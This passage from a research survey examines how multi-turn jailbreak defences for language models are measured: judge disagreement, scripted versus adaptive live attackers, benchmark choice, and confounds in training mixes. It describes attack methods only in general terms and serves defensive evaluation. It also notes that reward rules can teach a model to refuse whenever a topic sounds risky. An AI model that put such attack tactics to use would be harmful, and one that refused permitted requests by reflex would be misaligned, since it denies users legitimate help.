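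These results only partly support the objection to judges. On Qwen, the rule-based version was safer than the judge-trained one, at 93.4% against 87.6%. On Llama, the judge-trained version was slightly safer on average and much safer on the recorded human attacks from the Scale AI study, whichever of six judges did the scoring. Training with the rule can also introduce errors. The rule counts every conversation that began from a harmful request as one to refuse, and the harmless conversations are general chat, so a model could earn most of the reward by refusing whenever a subject sounds risky.

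The researchers' check with six judges is useful well beyond their own method. The table shows the percentage of Llama 3.1 8B's replies judged safe on the CoSafe test before training, and on attacks based on AdvBench after three kinds of training.

| Judge | CoSafe, untrained | AdvBench, SFT | AdvBench, X-Boundary | AdvBench, rule-based reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 84.9 | 69.4 | 97.9 | 98.8 |
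| gpt-oss-20b | 69.6 | 77.3 | 97.7 | 99.6 |
| StrongREJECT | 42.4 | 81.1 | 99.4 | 99.4 |
| HarmBench classifier | 73.1 | 74.4 | 95.2 | 99.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 97.4 | 92.8 | 80.4 | 99.8 |
| Qwen3Guard | 90.1 | 52.9 | 36.8 | 98.4 |

The untrained model gave safe replies on CoSafe 42% or 97% of the time, depending on the judge. X-Boundary, which trains a model to separate harmful from harmless content in its internal representations, was the best of the six competing methods on AdvBench according to four judges and the worst according to the other two. One possible reason is that defences of this type can produce strange text instead of a refusal, and judges may score that text differently.

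The rule-based version scored above 98% with every judge, so its gain on AdvBench is unlikely to be one judge's mistake. It could still come from an error the judges share. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports requests on which its judges agreed almost unanimously but people disagreed with all of the judges.

### Scripted users and live ones

All these scores come from scripted users, and *ShallowDefend* lists adaptive attackers as an open limitation. Its tests replay the user's messages and let the trained model write its own replies. Red Queen's tests use a fixed conversation, including replies from a different model, and score only the last answer.

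Either kind of replay can overstate safety, because the user's messages were written to follow replies that the trained model didn't give. Suppose a recorded user gets a draft of a scam email at the second turn, then asks for a more urgent second paragraph. If the trained model refuses at the second turn, there is no second paragraph, and almost any answer to the next message will count as safe, whereas a live user would have tried something else. Replaying the recorded replies as well keeps the conversation coherent, but the trained model then has to continue from replies it didn't write. As in the DOOR experiment, it also has no chance to refuse early, which can make it look less safe than it is.

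*MultiTurnPSB* (Sheoran and Hao, 2026) compared a fixed script with a live attacker on 466 medical questions, each followed by three more messages. By the fourth turn, GPT-4.1 mini had given unsafe answers 58.6% of the time with the script and 78.8% of the time with the live attacker. When the attacker could reword its messages but had to follow the script's order of tactics, the rate was 59.7%, about the same as with the script. Most of the 20-point gap therefore came from the live attacker's ability to choose its next tactic.

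The size of the gap probably depends on the model. Against the same live attacker, Claude Sonnet 4.5 started at almost the same rate as GPT-4.1 mini (31.8% against 34.8%), but its rate had fallen to 4.1% by the fourth turn. GPT-4o mini was both the attacker and the judge here, so the exact rates are somewhat uncertain, but only a very large judging error could explain a gap of 75 points.

A fixed test can misstate the gain from training as well as the final level of safety. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* includes models trained by SFT to answer disguised requests as they answer direct ones. On fixed single-turn attacks, ASR fell from 32% to zero for Qwen3 4B. An attacker trained against each model succeeded on about 12% of requests against the same trained model, but on 97% against untrained models on average. The fixed test therefore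 overstated how safe the model had become and understated how much the training had helped. (The paper's abstract gives a worse average for these SFT models than its results section does.)

A safety-trained model used as a live attacker may refuse to attack. When Sheoran and Hao used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the attacker, it refused to write 54% of the fourth-turn messages, and their program sent the refusals to the target as if a user had written them. *ADVERSA* (2026), a small study of Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.2 over ten turns, also found that its attacker's refusals made the targets look more resistant. A low ASR against a live attacker is therefore weak evidence of resistance unless someone has checked what the attacker sent.

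### The choice of test set

*MultiBreak* compares the same models on five sets of multi-turn attacks, with one try per conversation and two judges. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for two of the models.

| Test set | Llama 3.1 8B, Llama Guard | Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o mini | GPT-4.1 mini, Llama Guard | GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoSafe | 6.3% | 45.6% | 1.9% | 55.2% |
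| Red Queen | 7.0% | 7.9% | 6.2% | 58.2% |
| SafeDialBench | 11.8% | 40.5% | 7.8% | 63.9% |
| Scale AI's human attacks | 48.8% | 51.2% | 40.2% | 70.1% |
| MultiBreak | 68.2% | 63.0% | 74.8% | 80.4% |

With Llama Guard as the judge, GPT-4.1 mini's attack success rate (ASR) ranges from 1.9% on CoSafe to 74.8% on another test set. A safety method could therefore lower the ASR by at most 1.9 points on CoSafe, while the same method might lower it by 50 points on the newest set.

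The newest set is harder partly because its makers kept conversations that had already succeeded against several open models, according to the same two judges used in the table. This selects for strong attacks, but also for conversations that the judges wrongly score as successful. The set's ASRs therefore measure how well a model withstands attacks that have worked before, rather than how often attackers in general succeed.

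The judges' errors also varied with the model being judged, and this kind of error distorts comparisons between models the most. In a human check on the new set, Llama Guard wrongly flagged 60% of the harmless answers from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and none of those from GPT-4.1 mini. The GPT judge agreed with people on 13% of the DeepSeek model's answers and 91% of GPT-4.1 mini's.

Studies that use the same test set and judge can still report different ASRs. *ShallowDefend* also tested the untrained Llama 3.1 8B on 500 conversations from *MultiBreak*, with Llama Guard 3 as one of the judges. Its figures imply an ASR of about 42%, compared with 68% in the table. The choice of conversations, the sampling settings or the text shown to the judge could account for the difference. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, does not compare published multi-turn ASRs because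 the studies differ in their requests, turn limits, model versions, judges and stopping rules.

### What else differs between two training mixes

Even a perfect test would leave the cause of a gain uncertain. Two mixes often differ in size as well as content. XGuard-Train, for example, supplied more than eight times as many conversations as SafeMTData. The answers may also differ. In the ReSA experiments, rewriting the answers to WildJailbreak's prompts improved defense against unfamiliar attacks more than adding new sources of prompts did, so a researcher who made both changes at once could have wrongly credited the prompts with most of the gain.

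Two training mixes that produce the same ASR with one try could produce very different ASRs with ten. Suppose two models both have an ASR of 10% with one try. In the first, every request has a 10% chance of succeeding, so ten independent tries raise the ASR to 65%. In the second, a tenth of the requests always succeed and the rest never do, so the ASR stays at 10%. Chouldechova and colleagues found that changing a model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are, can greatly change how the chance of success varies between requests while barely changing the ASR with one try. The unexplained differences between X-Teaming's published figures may partly reflect different numbers of tries.

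Poor tuning is an underrated reason for competing methods to score badly. When *ShallowDefend* moved from Llama to Qwen3, four competing methods at first produced models that scored no better than the untrained one. DPO needed a higher learning rate and eight passes through the data, after which its average safety score was 80.2%, up from 46.1% before training. For MUSE, only 32% of the preferred answers in the default data were refusals, and switching to a subset with 89% refusals fixed the problem. With the default settings alone, the paper would have reported that none of the four methods worked on Qwen3. Poor tuning could also explain some of DPO's weak results in other comparisons, including the contrastive erasure study.

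Small test sets make the measured gains noisy. With 100 test conversations and an attack success rate of 30%, the 95% margin of error is about nine percentage points either way, and with 500 it is still about four. These margins account only for which conversations were chosen for the test. Retraining the same model with a different random seed could shift the result further, and few of these studies report repeated runs.

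Most of the controlled comparisons also use models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and results don't always carry over to larger ones. In Irpan and colleagues' work, training on safety answers from an older model made both Gemma models more cautious than training on their own answers did, but it made Gemini less cautious.

Finally, many of the comparisons stop after SFT or DPO, whereas a commercial model usually also goes through long reinforcement learning. Later stages can outweigh an earlier difference. Olmo 3's largest safety gain came during reinforcement learning, and in *TurnWise* extra turns helped with SFT but not with DPO. The share of multi-turn attacks in an SFT mix might likewise have a large effect right after SFT but very little in the finished model.

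### Tests of current models

Evaluations of frontier models avoid the problem of size but provide less evidence about training data. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* summarises two years of testing up to December 2025. The Institute found that safeguards were improving and protection varied between companies, but testers could still get past every system's safeguards in some way. These findings cover attacks in general, not only conversational ones.

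In the Cisco report *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested closed frontier models with both single prompts and conversations. The two tests ranked the models differently, as in the older comparisons of open models.

Automated judges are no more dependable on stronger models. *MultiBreak* reports an attack success rate against GPT-5 on CoSafe of 0.6% with Llama Guard as the judge and 51.9% with GPT-4o mini. Even a reliable ranking of frontier models couldn't show which training mix works best, because the models differ in almost everything else and the developers of closed models rarely publish their safety data.
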